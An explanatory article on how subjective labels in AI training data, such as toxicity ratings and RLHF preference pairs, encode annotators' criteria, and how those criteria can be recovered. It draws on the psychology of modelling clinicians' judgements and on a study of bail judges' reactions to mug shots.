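# Subjective labels in AI training data and how the criteria behind them can be recovered

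## What a subjective label records and what it leaves out

Many AI models learn from examples that people have marked with an answer. A comment filter learns from comments that readers marked "toxic" or "not toxic". A chatbot learns in part from pairs of replies with the better one marked. The answer is called a label, and whoever gives it is an annotator, usually a person but sometimes another AI model. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs match the labels. Developers then check how well the outputs match on held-out examples, which were not used in training.

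A subjective label records a judgement on which careful, informed annotators can disagree without any of them making a mistake, unlike a label for a plain fact, such as whether a photograph contains a cat. Datasets usually store the annotator's choice without the reasons for it. A model trained on these labels learns some standard for reproducing them, but anyone who wants to know the standard has to work it out afterwards. Researchers have been attempting this since the 1960s, first with clinicians' diagnoses and more recently with chatbots.

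### One comment, from instruction to model

Civil Comments, a service that hosted reader comments for news sites, closed in 2017. Jigsaw, a unit of Google, then had crowdworkers label its archive of nearly two million comments. Jigsaw defined toxicity as anything "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable that would make someone want to leave a conversation" (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019, *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*). About ten annotators rated each comment for toxicity, though some comments had more than a hundred raters. *A benchmark for toxic comment classification on Civil Comments dataset* (2023) describes the stored score as the fraction of annotators who rated the comment toxic.

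One of the comments reads "Who would read a book by a woman." It scored 0.83, so roughly five in six annotators found it toxic. *Reading Between the Demographic Lines* (2020) uses it as an example and applies a common cut-off, which labels scores of 0.5 or more "toxic" and lower scores "non-toxic". The comment therefore went into training simply as "toxic". Another comment, "Why would you assume that the nurses in this story were women?", scored 0.0.

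This process involves three criteria. The written criterion is the one in the instructions, here Jigsaw's definition. The annotators' criterion is the one their choices follow, whether or not they could state it. The adopted criterion is the one the trained model's outputs follow. The annotators' criterion can differ from the written one, and the adopted criterion can differ from the annotators', though developers tend to hope that all three match.

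The written criterion doesn't specify who "someone" is, and a regular in a political forum will put up with remarks that drive a newcomer away. Annotators looking at the book comment have to fill that gap themselves, and they may click the same button for different reasons. One may object to the contempt for women, another to the sneering tone, and another may flag whatever a moderator would probably delete. Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) found in *Annotation Sensitivity* that the design of the form also affects the models that developers train on the resulting labels.

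Aggregation, the step that turns several annotators' labels into one, can shift the standard again. Suppose one annotator flags insults, another flags swearing and another flags attacks on groups. Under a majority vote, a comment is labelled toxic only if it contains at least two of these, a rule that none of the three annotators holds. Aggregation can also hide how strongly annotators agreed. With a cut-off at 0.5, a comment that six annotators in ten flagged gets the same label as one that all ten flagged. For *HateXplain*, Mathew, Saha and colleagues (2020) collected 20,148 posts from the social networks Twitter and Gab, asked three annotators to mark each as hate speech, offensive or normal, and took the majority answer. They excluded from their analysis the 919 posts that received three different answers. Whether developers should remove such disagreement or train on it is disputed.

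The model is trained only on text and labels, without the definition. Borkan and colleagues note that a machine learning system will often learn the simplest associations that predict the labels. Toxicity models have come to treat the names of frequently attacked groups, such as "gay" and "muslim", as signs of toxicity. This can happen even if no annotator held that view. If annotators flag only insults aimed at Muslims, a model trained on their labels can still learn to associate the word "muslim" with toxicity.

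The two comments about women illustrate how little we can infer from a few labels. A model that reacted to "woman" or "women" would mislabel the comment about nurses, so the labels rule out that shortcut. But a model that reacted to the opening words "Who would" would label both comments correctly, and so would one that detected contempt. More labels would rule out more of these alternatives, but provably not all of them.

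### Why annotators disagree

About one annotator in six did not find the book comment toxic. Perhaps some of them misread it or clicked the wrong button. Such slips are common. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of research on annotator disagreement, cites a finding that annotators answered inconsistently around 25% of the time across four language tasks. Wavering over a hard item can also lead a person to contradict their own earlier answer, but a clash of values between people cannot explain it.

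Other items are ambiguous because the text lacks information the annotator needs. *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (Khurana, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) mentions slurs that the targeted group has reclaimed. Whether a post containing one is hate speech depends on who wrote it, which the annotator usually cannot tell.

Unclear instructions produce disagreement even over clear text. In a sentence beginning "Berlin decided", "Berlin" is a place or an organisation depending on a convention that the guidelines may not state. The problem is larger for hate speech, because different teams define the term differently. *Explain the Flag* (2026) relabelled existing English, French and Greek datasets under its own definition and found generally low agreement with the original labels. The English and French originals seemed to use a narrower definition, while the Greek labels covered more because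 that dataset's makers had set out to collect offensive speech in general. Both sets of annotators could have followed their instructions faithfully and still disagreed.

Annotators can also disagree because they apply different standards. Khurana and colleagues give the example "I hate boomers", whose meaning is clear, but people disagree over whether a generation can be a target of hate speech. Standards can also differ between groups. In *Multi3Hate* (2024), which combines images with text, Chinese annotators marked about 63% of the items as hate speech and American annotators 51%. Kumar, Kelley and colleagues (2021), in *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, found that people who had experienced harassment were more likely to flag a random comment as toxic.

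Anyone trying to recover a criterion needs to know which of these is at work, because adding annotators reduces the effect of slips but does not reconcile different standards. The sources are hard to tell apart afterward. *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025) describes a classifier whose predictions differed from 597 of the 1,922 test labels in HateXplain. Two researchers reviewed those 597 labels and judged 335 problematic: demeaning remarks about a group were marked "normal", posts with no clear target were marked "hate speech", and the distinction between "offensive" and "hate speech" was inconsistent. They reviewed only labels that their own model contradicted, so the result does not estimate the dataset's error rate. Some of the labels they judged mistaken may instead reflect another person's threshold.

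### Cohen's kappa

The obvious measure of agreement is the share of items on which two annotators give the same answer. It flatters them when one answer is rare. Suppose annotators A and B each label 100 comments, with this result:

| | B: toxic | B: not toxic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: toxic | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| A: not toxic | 5 | 85 | 90 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

They agree on 90 comments, which sounds impressive. But each of them flags 10% of comments, so if they flagged at random they would still agree 82% of the time: 0.1 × 0.1 for "toxic" plus 0.9 × 0.9 for "not toxic". Cohen's kappa measures how much of the possible agreement beyond chance they achieved:

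κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If A and B had each flagged half the comments and still agreed on 90, chance agreement would have been 0.50 and kappa 0.80. Krippendorff's alpha, a closely related measure, equals 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement, and it works with any number of annotators and with missing ratings. Under a common convention, kappa is low below 0.40, moderate from 0.40 to 0.60, and substantial above 0.60.

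Raters' agreement on emotion labels is often low. For *GoEmotions*, Demszky, Movshovitz-Attias and colleagues (2020) gave raters a definition and example texts for each of 27 emotions and had them label 58,000 Reddit comments. Agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.75 for gratitude and 0.10 for grief, and averaged about 0.29 across the 27 emotions. It was presumably high for gratitude because people who feel it write "thank you".

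Hate speech figures vary more. Belay, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) tabulate 40 datasets in *Beyond Majority Voting*. In the Gab Hate Corpus, an English collection, all annotators agreed on 75% of the posts, but kappa was only 0.28. Fewer than one in ten of its posts count as hate, so the worked example above is close to real conditions. Belay, Ahmad and colleagues' hate speech datasets in African languages range from 0.36 for Somali to 0.79 for Kinyarwanda. *Listening to Affected Communities to Define Extreme Speech* (2022) reports a lower figure, 0.23, for its three grades of extreme speech.

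Expertise may help annotators agree. Mathew and colleagues reported an alpha of 0.46 for HateXplain's crowdworkers. *Disagreeing Rationales* (2026) reports 0.42 for the same crowdworkers and 0.75 for two experts who labelled Portuguese comments about Brazilian politicians. But the experts also had an easier task, since they chose between two categories instead of three.

A low kappa can result from careless annotators, ambiguous texts, vague instructions or a divided public, and the cause can't be identified from the kappa alone. A high kappa is evidence that the annotators share a criterion, but not that they share the written one.

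### Preference pairs and reward models

Few people could define a good chatbot answer, but most can say which of two they like better. Developers exploit this in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, breaks into four steps:

1. Annotators rank different answers to the same prompt. In the simplest case there are two answers, and the result is a preference pair.
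2. Where several annotators ranked the same answers, developers aggregate the rankings.
3. Developers train a reward model on the rankings, which can then give a score to any answer at all.
4. The chatbot writes answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning adjusts the chatbot so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

A little arithmetic links the scores in step 3 to the choices in step 1. In the usual set-up, the gap between two scores determines the predicted chance that an annotator prefers answer A to answer B:

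P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If two responses have equal scores, each has a 50% predicted chance of being chosen. A lead of one point raises the chance to 73%, and a lead of three points raises it to 95%. Training adjusts the reward model until these predictions fit the recorded choices as closely as possible. The predictions depend only on the differences between scores, so adding ten points to every score would not change them. A popular variant, direct preference optimization (DPO), skips the separate reward model and trains the chatbot directly on the pairs. In another variant, an AI model, rather than people, ranks the responses.

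A preference pair leaves out even more than a "toxic" label does. The preferred answer may have been more accurate, longer, friendlier or better laid out, probably several of these at once, and the label is the same whichever of them led the annotator to choose it. The criterion can also change at an extra stage, because the reward model learns one from the pairs and the chatbot then learns one from the reward model's scores. During reinforcement learning, the reward model scores the chatbot's answers, some of which may well be unlike any that annotators compared.

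The written criteria given to annotators can lack detail. OpenAI told annotators for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, to make sure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". An annotator choosing between a more helpful answer and a more truthful one needs some way to weigh helpfulness against truthfulness.

### What annotators are there to do

The developers' reason for asking annotators determines whether a gap between the written criterion and the annotators' criterion is a fault. Coyne distinguishes three possible roles for annotators.

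Under the extension model, annotators stand in for designers who lack the time to judge every case. The right label is the one the designers would have given, and the designers may overrule any other. OpenAI's InstructGPT team wrote that it was aligning the language model to its own preferences as researchers. It chose annotators by how often they agreed with its own labels, with 75% agreement as a soft threshold.

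Under the evidence model, annotators tell designers things the designers don't know. These may be facts, such as whether a medication dose is correct, or a community's views, such as whether people would find a remark offensive. Coyne places a 2022 Anthropic project under this model because its researchers mostly let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit. That placement is debatable, since letting people decide what a word means comes close to letting them set the standard.

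The authority model gives annotators who form a representative sample of the public the power to decide how the system behaves, as a sort of "mini-legislature". Coyne's example is jury learning, a 2022 method in which the developer chooses which groups determine a classifier's output, and in what proportions.

One in six annotators did not label the book comment toxic, and the meaning of that disagreement depends on the annotators' role. If they are applying Jigsaw's judgement on its behalf, either the minority or the majority misread Jigsaw's intention, and Jigsaw can say which. If they are evidence of community opinion, the score of 0.83 is the finding, and rounding it up to "toxic" hides the disagreement. If they have the authority to decide what counts as toxic, the minority were outvoted.

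How much weight to give kappa also depends on the annotators' role. High agreement is a sensible target when annotators extend the designers' views or report facts, but a poor one when they are meant to represent a public that disagrees, because removing dissenters would then defeat the purpose. Coyne argues that most RLHF instructions leave the role unstated, so some annotators guess at company policy while others consult their own conscience or their idea of public opinion. The labels then mix answers to different questions, which may explain part of the low agreement in the field. This is plausible but untested. Coyne bases the argument on the wording of published instructions and calls for experiments on how wording affects annotators.

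### Why the adopted criterion matters

Once a model is in use, the criterion it adopted decides every new case, without annotators. Developers usually check the model on held-out data, but this test can miss a bad criterion. About 8% of the Civil Comments archive counts as toxic, so a filter that let everything through would match 92% of the labels. Better measures catch that failure, but they have more trouble with a model that flags comments for containing the word "gay", because held-out comments normally come from the same source as the training comments. If most comments there that contain the word are abusive, the shortcut improves the model's test score just as it did in training, but it fails when somebody mentions being gay in a friendly conversation.

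A health survey is a cleaner case because its written criterion was unusually firm. For *Structured Disagreement in Health-Literacy Annotation*, Kellert, Kondury and colleagues (2026) collected 6,323 answers to questions about COVID-19 in Ecuador and Peru. Four annotators scored them against guidance from the World Health Organization and national health ministries. The annotators were about equally strict, and which of them did the scoring accounted for only 1.1% of the variation in scores. The team's simple classifier, trained only on weighted word frequencies, matched 84% of held-out labels for whether an answer was correct.

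Scores leaned towards "fully correct", so always guessing "correct" would have achieved some of that 84%. Even so, the classifier did well using a standard that no health ministry would accept, because a model that only counts words must give the same label to "old people are at greater risk than young people" and "young people are at greater risk than old people".

More capable models can take word order into account, but they may still label a text for different reasons than the annotators did. Mathew and colleagues asked annotators to highlight the words that justified each label of hate speech or offensive speech, then compared the highlights with the words that drove the models' decisions. Models that classified very well did not score high on this comparison. For one antisemitic post, four of the six models shown labeled it hate speech, as the annotators had, but relied on different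 sets of words. BERT, a widely used language model of the time, relied on several of the words the annotators had highlighted but labeled the post offensive rather than hate speech.

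## Clinical diagnosis and regression models of expert judgement

Psychologists studied labels given without reasons long before comment filters existed. A clinician who reads a patient's test results and writes down a diagnosis is labelling an example, and often can't explain the label well. Slovic (1968), in *Analyzing the Expert Judge*, repeats a story about a radiologist famous for diagnostic skill. When asked why a certain shadow on an X-ray was a secondary cancer, the radiologist replied, "Because it looks like it!" Other experts list dozens of factors and give a rationale for each, but Slovic warned that these lists may not match how the experts make their judgements.

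The alternative is to infer the criteria from the judgements. Dawes, in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), credits the idea to Henry Wallace, later Vice-President of the United States, who in 1923 proposed using linear equations to find out what corn judges had in mind. Psychologists took up the method in earnest around 1960, and researchers now apply a version of it to people's choices between chatbot answers.

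### Hoffman's equations

In *The Paramorphic Representation of Clinical Judgment* (1960), the psychologist Paul Hoffman set out the method for modelling clinicians' judgements. For every case, the judge sees only the same set of features, expressed as numbers or ordered categories, such as a profile of test scores. Hoffman accepted that clinicians also draw on interviews and impressions, but a researcher who doesn't know what information a judge had cannot work out how the judge combined it.

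The judge then rates a hundred or so cases, and the researcher fits a linear regression. This is a procedure for finding the weights that bring a weighted sum of the features as close as possible to the ratings:

predicted rating = b₁ × feature 1 + b₂ × feature 2 + … + bₖ × feature k

The weights describe the judge. The usual measure of their fit is the correlation between predicted and actual ratings, which is 1 if the two have a perfect positive linear relation and 0 if they have no linear relation.

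Two of Hoffman's judges rated the intelligence of 100 people from nine pieces of information about each, and rated the same profiles again several days later. For Judge 15, the equation's predictions correlated 0.95 with the ratings, while the judge's two sets of ratings correlated 0.88 with each other, so the equation predicted the ratings better than the judge's other set did. For Judge 18, the two correlations were 0.83 and 0.84. After Hoffman allowed for this judge's inconsistency, the equation still left about 18% of the variation in the ratings unexplained, so a weighted sum described Judge 18 less completely than Judge 15.

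Interpreting the weights is harder than fitting them. Suppose that a judge's ratings of intelligence correlate 0.40 with school grades and not at all with hours of study, and that grades and hours of study correlate 0.71 with each other. Regression gives grades a weight of 0.80 and hours of study a weight of −0.57. These numbers come from Hoffman, though the example of grades and study does not. He distrusted the second weight because that feature did not correlate with the ratings. He proposed a "relative weight" instead, which is the regression weight multiplied by the feature's own correlation with the ratings and divided by the square of the equation's overall correlation, so that the relative weights add up to 1. Grades get a relative weight of 1.00 and hours of study get 0.

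That may be wrong. A judge who is less impressed by good grades when they took long hours of work would produce exactly these correlations, and the relative weight would be zero for a feature the judge was using. So even with one judge and two features, the description depends on which index of importance the researcher prefers.

### Why Hoffman called the result "paramorphic"

Hoffman did not think an equation could reveal a judge's thinking, even if it predicted every rating perfectly. He compared two formulas, X + Y and √(X² + Y² + 2XY), which give the same answer for any pair of positive scores because the expression under the root equals (X + Y)². The first takes a single addition and the second also takes squaring, multiplying and a square root, but no collection of ratings could show which calculation a judge had carried out.

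He took the word "paramorphic" from mineralogy. Calcite and aragonite have the same chemical formula, calcium carbonate, but different crystal structures, which optical tests reveal. A regression equation is like the formula in that it is accurate at its own level but does not specify the underlying structure.

This limitation did not worry Hoffman, who wanted models that predicted judgements and suggested further tests. It also does not matter to someone who only wants to know the judge's criterion, as long as the rival formulas agree on every possible case. The problem is more serious when two formulas agree on the cases the judge rated but disagree on others.

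### Linear and configural judges

In a weighted sum, each feature adds or subtracts the same amount whatever the other features are. Psychologists call judgement that works this way linear. They call it configural if the effect of one feature depends on another, as when a doctor worries about a fever only in a patient who has recently had surgery. Clinicians generally believed that their judgement was configural.

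Hoffman described a judge, "Psychologist D", who rated people's sociability from eight personality scales. D told an interviewer that some scales mattered only in pairs, and only when both scores were very high or very low. Hoffman built these rules into an equation that multiplied the paired scores and gave extra weight to extreme ones. Its predictions correlated 0.88 with D's ratings. A plain weighted sum of the eight scales did slightly better, at 0.91. Hoffman suggested that people may like to think of themselves as more complex than they are, but admitted that he was arguing from a sample of one.

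Hoffman, Slovic and Rorer (1968) looked for configural use more directly by constructing cases instead of collecting them. If the cases cover the combinations of features in a balanced way, analysis of variance can separate the effect of each feature from interactions, the effects of features acting together. Nine radiologists judged from seven X-ray signs whether gastric ulcers were malignant. By Slovic's account, the radiologists combined signs configurally in many instances, but this had only a slight influence overall. A weighted sum of the signs could predict most of the variation in their diagnoses.

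Slovic next applied the technique to two young stockbrokers. Broker A picked 11 facts on which he could comfortably base a recommendation, including dividend yield, the trend in profit margins and the ratio of price to earnings. Slovic reduced each fact to two values, such as high or low, and selected a balanced set of 128 from the 2,048 possible companies. The brokers rated each company on a nine-point scale from a strong recommendation not to buy to a strong recommendation to buy, which took them nine or ten hours at home. Broker A had recruited Broker B as someone with a similar approach, but their ratings correlated at only 0.32.

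A weighted sum can miss preferences that depend on a combination of facts. Broker A preferred a high dividend yield when profit margins were falling and a low yield when they were rising. The two effects nearly cancelled out, so his average rating was 5.56 for companies with a low yield and 5.67 for companies with a high one. He explained that a good dividend makes up for poor prospects, whereas a growing company that pays a large dividend is probably not investing enough in its growth. Of the five facts that had no reliable effect on his ratings by themselves, four had an effect in combination with others.

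How configural the brokers were overall depends on the method of counting:

| Measure of configural use | Broker A | Broker B |
|---|---|---|
| Interactions' share of the variance in ratings | 7% | 5% |
| Interactions' share of the total size of effects | 27% | 19% |
| Share of variance, if every effect of an interacting feature counts | 36% | 85% |

The first measure is low partly because variance depends on the squares of the effects, so an effect one third as large as another contributes only one ninth as much. Slovic preferred the second measure and concluded that the brokers' judgement was substantially configural. Two brokers are too few to show how experts in general think, but their case shows that an equation can predict ratings well and still be wrong about a feature that matters. The weighted sum fitted Broker A's ratings well, but it would be wrong to conclude from it that he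 ignored dividends.

### The lens model

All of this concerns what judges do, whether or not they are right. Checking their accuracy requires knowing the outcome, the fact they are trying to predict, such as the patient's true diagnosis. The standard tool for this is the lens model. *Kenneth R. Hammond's contributions to the study of judgment and decision making* (Dhami and Mumpower, 2018) recounts how Hammond took the model from his teacher Egon Brunswik and applied it to clinical judgement. The features sit between the outcome and the judge like a lens. The researcher fits two regressions to the same features, one predicting the outcome and the other predicting the judge's ratings, and compares them.

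Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, gives the resulting equation in this form:

rₐ = G × Rₑ × Rₛ + C × √(1 − Rₑ²) × √(1 − Rₛ²)

- rₐ is the judge's accuracy, the correlation between the ratings and the outcome.
- Rₑ is how well the best weighted sum of the features predicts the outcome (the e stands for "environment").
- Rₛ is how well a weighted sum of the features predicts the judge's ratings (the s stands for "subject"). It corresponds roughly to reconstruction accuracy, the share of unseen labels that a proposed criterion predicts correctly.
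- G is the correlation between the two equations' predictions. It is high if the judge weights the features in much the way that would predict the outcome best.
- C is the correlation between the parts of the outcome and of the ratings that the two equations fail to predict. It is above zero if the judge picks up something true that weighted sums miss, for instance through skilled configural use.

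Lewis Goldberg applied the equation to data that the psychologist Paul Meehl had gathered in the 1950s. The data covered 861 psychiatric patients whom hospitals and clinics had diagnosed as clearly psychotic or clearly neurotic. At the time, "psychotic" meant that a patient had lost contact with reality, and "neurotic" meant that a patient was disturbed but had not. Each patient had completed the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI), a questionnaire that yields a profile of 11 scores. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists, some of them still trainees, saw only the profiles and rated each from least to most psychotic on an 11-step scale. Meehl had chosen the task because MMPI users believed that the pattern of scores mattered more than the individual scores, which implied that a weighted sum would do badly.

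For the average psychologist, G was 0.68, Rₑ was 0.46, Rₛ was 0.77 and C was 0.08. Putting these into the equation gives:

0.68 × 0.46 × 0.77 + 0.08 × 0.89 × 0.64 ≈ 0.24 + 0.05 = 0.29

Goldberg measured an average accuracy of 0.28; the small gap comes from rounding and multiplying averages. Most of the psychologists' modest accuracy therefore came from the part of their judgement that a weighted sum can describe.

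### Why a model of a judge can beat the judge

Goldberg then used each psychologist's equation to make the diagnoses. He had fitted the equations only to the psychologists' ratings, without using the patients' true diagnoses. Even so, 25 of the 29 equations were more accurate than the psychologist they were fitted to. Average accuracy was 0.28 for the psychologists and 0.31 for the equations.

The lens model shows where the gain comes from. A weighted sum predicts itself perfectly, so Rₛ becomes 1 and the second half of the equation disappears, leaving G × Rₑ, or 0.68 × 0.46 ≈ 0.31. Replacing the psychologist lowers accuracy by about 0.05, because any valid insight the weighted sum could not capture is lost. It also raises accuracy by about 0.07, because the weighted sum applies the same weights every time. People get tired, bored or distracted, and may rate the same profile differently on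 different days. These fluctuations have nothing to do with the patient, so removing them improves accuracy.

If inconsistency is the reason, averaging many psychologists' ratings should also help, because their random errors would tend to cancel out. Averaging did help. The average of all 29 psychologists' ratings had an accuracy of 0.35, and an equation fitted to that average did no better, at 0.33. The equations also held up on patients not used to build them. When Goldberg fitted them to a tenth of the patients and tested them on the rest, they still beat the psychologists in 72% of comparisons.

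Dawes knew of one published case in which judges outperformed the models of them. In a 1976 study by Robert Libby, 43 bank loan officers judged from five financial ratios which of 60 firms would go bankrupt. On average, the officers classified 74% of the firms correctly and the models classified 72% correctly. Goldberg noticed that some of the ratios had very lopsided distributions. After he rescaled them and refitted the equations, 72% of the models were more accurate than the loan officers they modelled. A "model of the judge" therefore depends on how the researcher chooses to express the features.

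The psychologists' ratings also reflected more than a weighted sum of the scores. In *Theory and Configurality in Clinical Judgments of Expert and Novice Psychologists*, Ganzach (1997) reanalysed Meehl's data, suspecting that clinicians give extra weight to whichever scores look most pathological. Such a clinician would rate a patient with one alarming score and one normal score as more disturbed than a patient with two middling scores, even though the averages are the same. Ganzach therefore added a term for the spread of scores in a profile. It made a reliable difference for 25 of the 29 psychologists, and a larger one for the 13 experienced staff than for the 16 trainees.

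The extra term explained only about 1% of the variance in the ratings, so leaving it out would barely affect overall prediction. But a linear model would have missed the main difference between the staff and the trainees, because both groups gave the individual scales very similar weights. Ganzach attributes the difference to professional training that concentrates on pathology. The training brought no visible gain in accuracy, which was about 0.28 for both groups. It is less clear whether the habit was a mistake, because the test for a matching pattern in the true diagnoses was too weak to detect one of realistic size.

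### Dawes and the random weights

Goldberg's result can be read as flattering to experts: they have sound principles but apply them unevenly, and the equation would be their expertise with the inconsistency removed. Robyn Dawes argued this in 1971, but wrote "I was wrong" in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor* (1972).

What changed his mind was a test that he had at first thought too absurd to run. He had a research assistant build equations with random weights. Each feature kept its sensible direction, so that a higher aptitude score always counted in a student's favour, but chance decided how much it counted. They made 10,000 such equations for each of several prediction tasks and compared their average accuracy with that of the judges and of the models fitted to the judges. In his 1979 article Dawes lists five comparisons, all as correlations with the outcome:

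| Task | Judges | Models of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis (Goldberg's psychologists) | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Graduate students' grades, judged by Illinois students | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Graduate students' grades, judged by Oregon students | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Later faculty ratings, judged by an admissions committee | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
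| Values that experimenters gave to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

Random weights beat the judges on four tasks and tied on the fifth. They also did about as well as the models of the judges, better on three tasks and worse on two. Giving every feature the same weight did better than either. Anyone who knew which scales point towards psychosis could therefore have achieved most of the improvement from 0.28 to 0.31 without studying Goldberg's psychologists.

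Different weighted sums of the same features tend to give similar results. Suppose one judge uses X + 2Y and another uses 2X + Y, where X and Y vary equally. Their ratings correlate 0.80 if X and Y are unrelated, and about 0.93 if X and Y correlate 0.5, as grades and test scores might. Because human judges are also inconsistent, an equation with quite wrong weights can predict a judge's ratings nearly as well as one with the right weights. Dawes concluded that linear models are excellent for making decisions but "lousy models of human judgment", because they fit almost any data.

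Good prediction therefore does not show that the fitted weights are the judge's true weights, though they may be. With enough varied cases, regression can still tell the two judges apart. It needs cases with a high X and a low Y, or the reverse, because the two criteria lead to different judgements on them. Such cases are rare when the features are correlated, as they usually are in real patients and students. Slovic's invented companies were better for this purpose because the design made the 11 facts independent of one another.

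Experts are still needed to decide which features to measure and whether each one raises or lowers the prediction. Dawes cites a 1972 study by Hillel Einhorn in which doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded several features of each biopsy and gave an overall rating of severity. The overall ratings had virtually no correlation with how long the patients lived, but a regression that combined the features recorded by the same doctors did predict survival.

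### Asking the judges

Hoffman also tried the simpler method of asking judges for their criteria, by having them divide 100 points among the features according to importance. Judge 18's points agreed closely with the relative weights from the regression, while Judge 15's differed markedly on three of the nine features. Psychologist D overrated the two paired features he thought he was using. Hoffman added that an equation with fitted weights would reproduce D's ratings better than one with D's stated weights, but that comparison is unfair because regression weights are by definition the ones that fit best.

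Slovic's brokers also divided 100 points among the facts. Broker A's points were extremely close to Slovic's preferred index, which was based on the size of each fact's effects, and Broker B's were less close. By the index based on variance, both brokers seemed to judge their own weights poorly. Slovic took this as a reason to prefer the first index, because experts ought to have some insight into their own weights. That is a reasonable way to choose an index, but the brokers' agreement with it can't then also count as evidence that they had insight.

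Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson made the best-known case against self-report in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In one of their studies, 52 shoppers examined four pairs of nylon stockings in a row and said which was the best. The pairs were identical, but 40% of the shoppers chose the one on the far right and 12% the one on the far left. None of them mentioned position when explaining their choice, and nearly all denied that it had influenced them when the experimenters asked. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgements. People explain their judgements with a plausible theory, often the same one an outsider would offer, and are right when that theory happens to be right. If so, asking annotators for their reasons may mainly reveal what they believe reasonable people do.

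Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller (1978) objected that the experimenters in some of these studies expected too much of participants. The experimenters often knew the cause of a choice only because they had compared groups under different conditions, whereas each participant had experienced just one. Ben Newell and David Shanks (2014) questioned the stockings study. Shoppers may have worked from left to right and kept the latest pair if it seemed no worse than the one before. If so, they chose by comparing quality, and "position" was the experimenters' description of the effect.

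Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980) that people can report fairly accurately what they are attending to while they do a task, but become unreliable when they have to explain themselves afterwards. In the 1960s, Benjamin Kleinmuntz had already tape-recorded clinicians thinking aloud as they made diagnoses, and had built a computer program from the transcripts. By Ericsson and Simon's standard, Broker A's account of dividends is weaker evidence, because he gave it after Slovic had shown him a graph of the pattern and asked him to explain it.

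How the question is asked may matter as much. Barry Reilly and Michael Doherty (1989) found that many people could pick out their own fitted weights from a set that included other people's, which suggests that they knew more about their criteria than they could put into numbers. Dawes's objection also applies to most of these studies, because they check stated weights against fitted ones. If very different weights predict a judge's ratings almost equally well, a gap between the stated and fitted weights may come from error in the regression rather than in the judge's account.

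## Bail decisions and what a model of judges saw in mug shots

The psychologists of the 1960s could fit an equation to a person's judgments only after reducing each case to a few numbers, such as test scores. A photograph does not come with a list of features. In *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation*, the economists Ludwig and Mullainathan (2024) trained a neural network to predict from defendants' photographs whom judges would jail. They then had to find out what the network's predictions depended on.

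### The judges' labels

Within a day or two of an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant will await trial at home or in jail. The wait is usually two to four months. By law, the decision should depend on the risk that the defendant would skip court or get arrested again. In the terms used so far, this risk is the written criterion, the judges are the annotators, and "detain" or "release" is the label.

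The cases come from Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, which includes Charlotte, and run from January 2017 to January 2020. After removing unsuitable records, Ludwig and Mullainathan had 51,751 arrests. They trained their models on 22,696 of them and report results for another 9,604, in which judges detained 23% of defendants. They did not use the remaining cases until the journal had accepted the article, and then found similar results in them. This helps guard against reporting a model that fits the test data by luck, which can happen when researchers try many models.

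As Ludwig and Mullainathan (2023) explain in the working-paper version, the label "detained" covers both defendants whom a judge sent to jail and defendants who could have gone free on bail, a cash deposit, but did not pay it within three days. They add that judges sometimes seem to deliberately set bail higher than defendants can pay. The label also combines the judge's decision with that of the magistrate who holds the first hearing.

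The network predicts the judge's decision rather than the defendant's behaviour. Some researchers have claimed to recognise criminals by their faces, but *The "Criminality from Face" Illusion* argues that any such attempt must fail. The *Case Study* on Calling Bullshit, a website about misleading uses of data, notes that a classifier trained on photographs of convicts may only be responding to whatever makes courts more likely to convict someone. Ludwig and Mullainathan were looking for this kind of influence.

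### How much a photograph predicts

They built one model from court records (the charge, past convictions, age and sex) and another from the pixels of the mug shot alone, then combined the two. To score them they used the AUC, which is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen detained defendant a higher score than a randomly chosen released one. Guessing scores 0.5. The combined model scored 0.780 and the photograph alone 0.625, so the photograph's share of the improvement over guessing was

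(0.625 − 0.5) / (0.780 − 0.5) ≈ 45%

Measured by variance explained, the face's share was 0.03 out of 0.11, or about 27%. This is the low end of the paper's claim that the face accounts for between a quarter and nearly half of the predictable variation in judges' decisions.

The combined model explained only 11% of all the variation in judges' decisions, and the photograph explained only 3%. Part of the photograph's share overlaps with the court records, since a face usually shows a person's sex and rough age. Some of it may also come from clothing, which is partly visible in the pictures. A few defendants seem to be wearing jail jumpsuits.

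Even so, judges detained the quarter of defendants with the highest photograph-based predictions 20.4 percentage points more often than the quarter with the lowest. The gap in detention rates between people arrested for violent and nonviolent offences was 4.8 points. This comparison somewhat overstates the photograph's relative importance, because it compares the two ends of a finely graded score with a crude two-way split in which "violent" covers both minor and serious assaults.

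Ludwig and Mullainathan tested whether rearrest risk could justify judges' use of faces. A one-unit rise in predicted rearrest risk went with a rise of 0.61 in detention, while a one-unit rise in the photograph-based prediction went with a rise of 0.70. If judges used the face only as a sign of rearrest risk, a one-unit rise in the photograph-based prediction should go with a rise of 0.70 / 0.61 ≈ 1.14 in actual rearrests. Among released defendants, rearrests rose by only 0.61. Nobody can observe rearrests among people in jail, but the relationship would have to be nearly five times as strong among them to close the gap. Ludwig and Mullainathan tentatively conclude that judges were making a mistake. But they had no usable data on missed court dates, the other risk that judges should consider, so the calculation covers only half of the written criterion.

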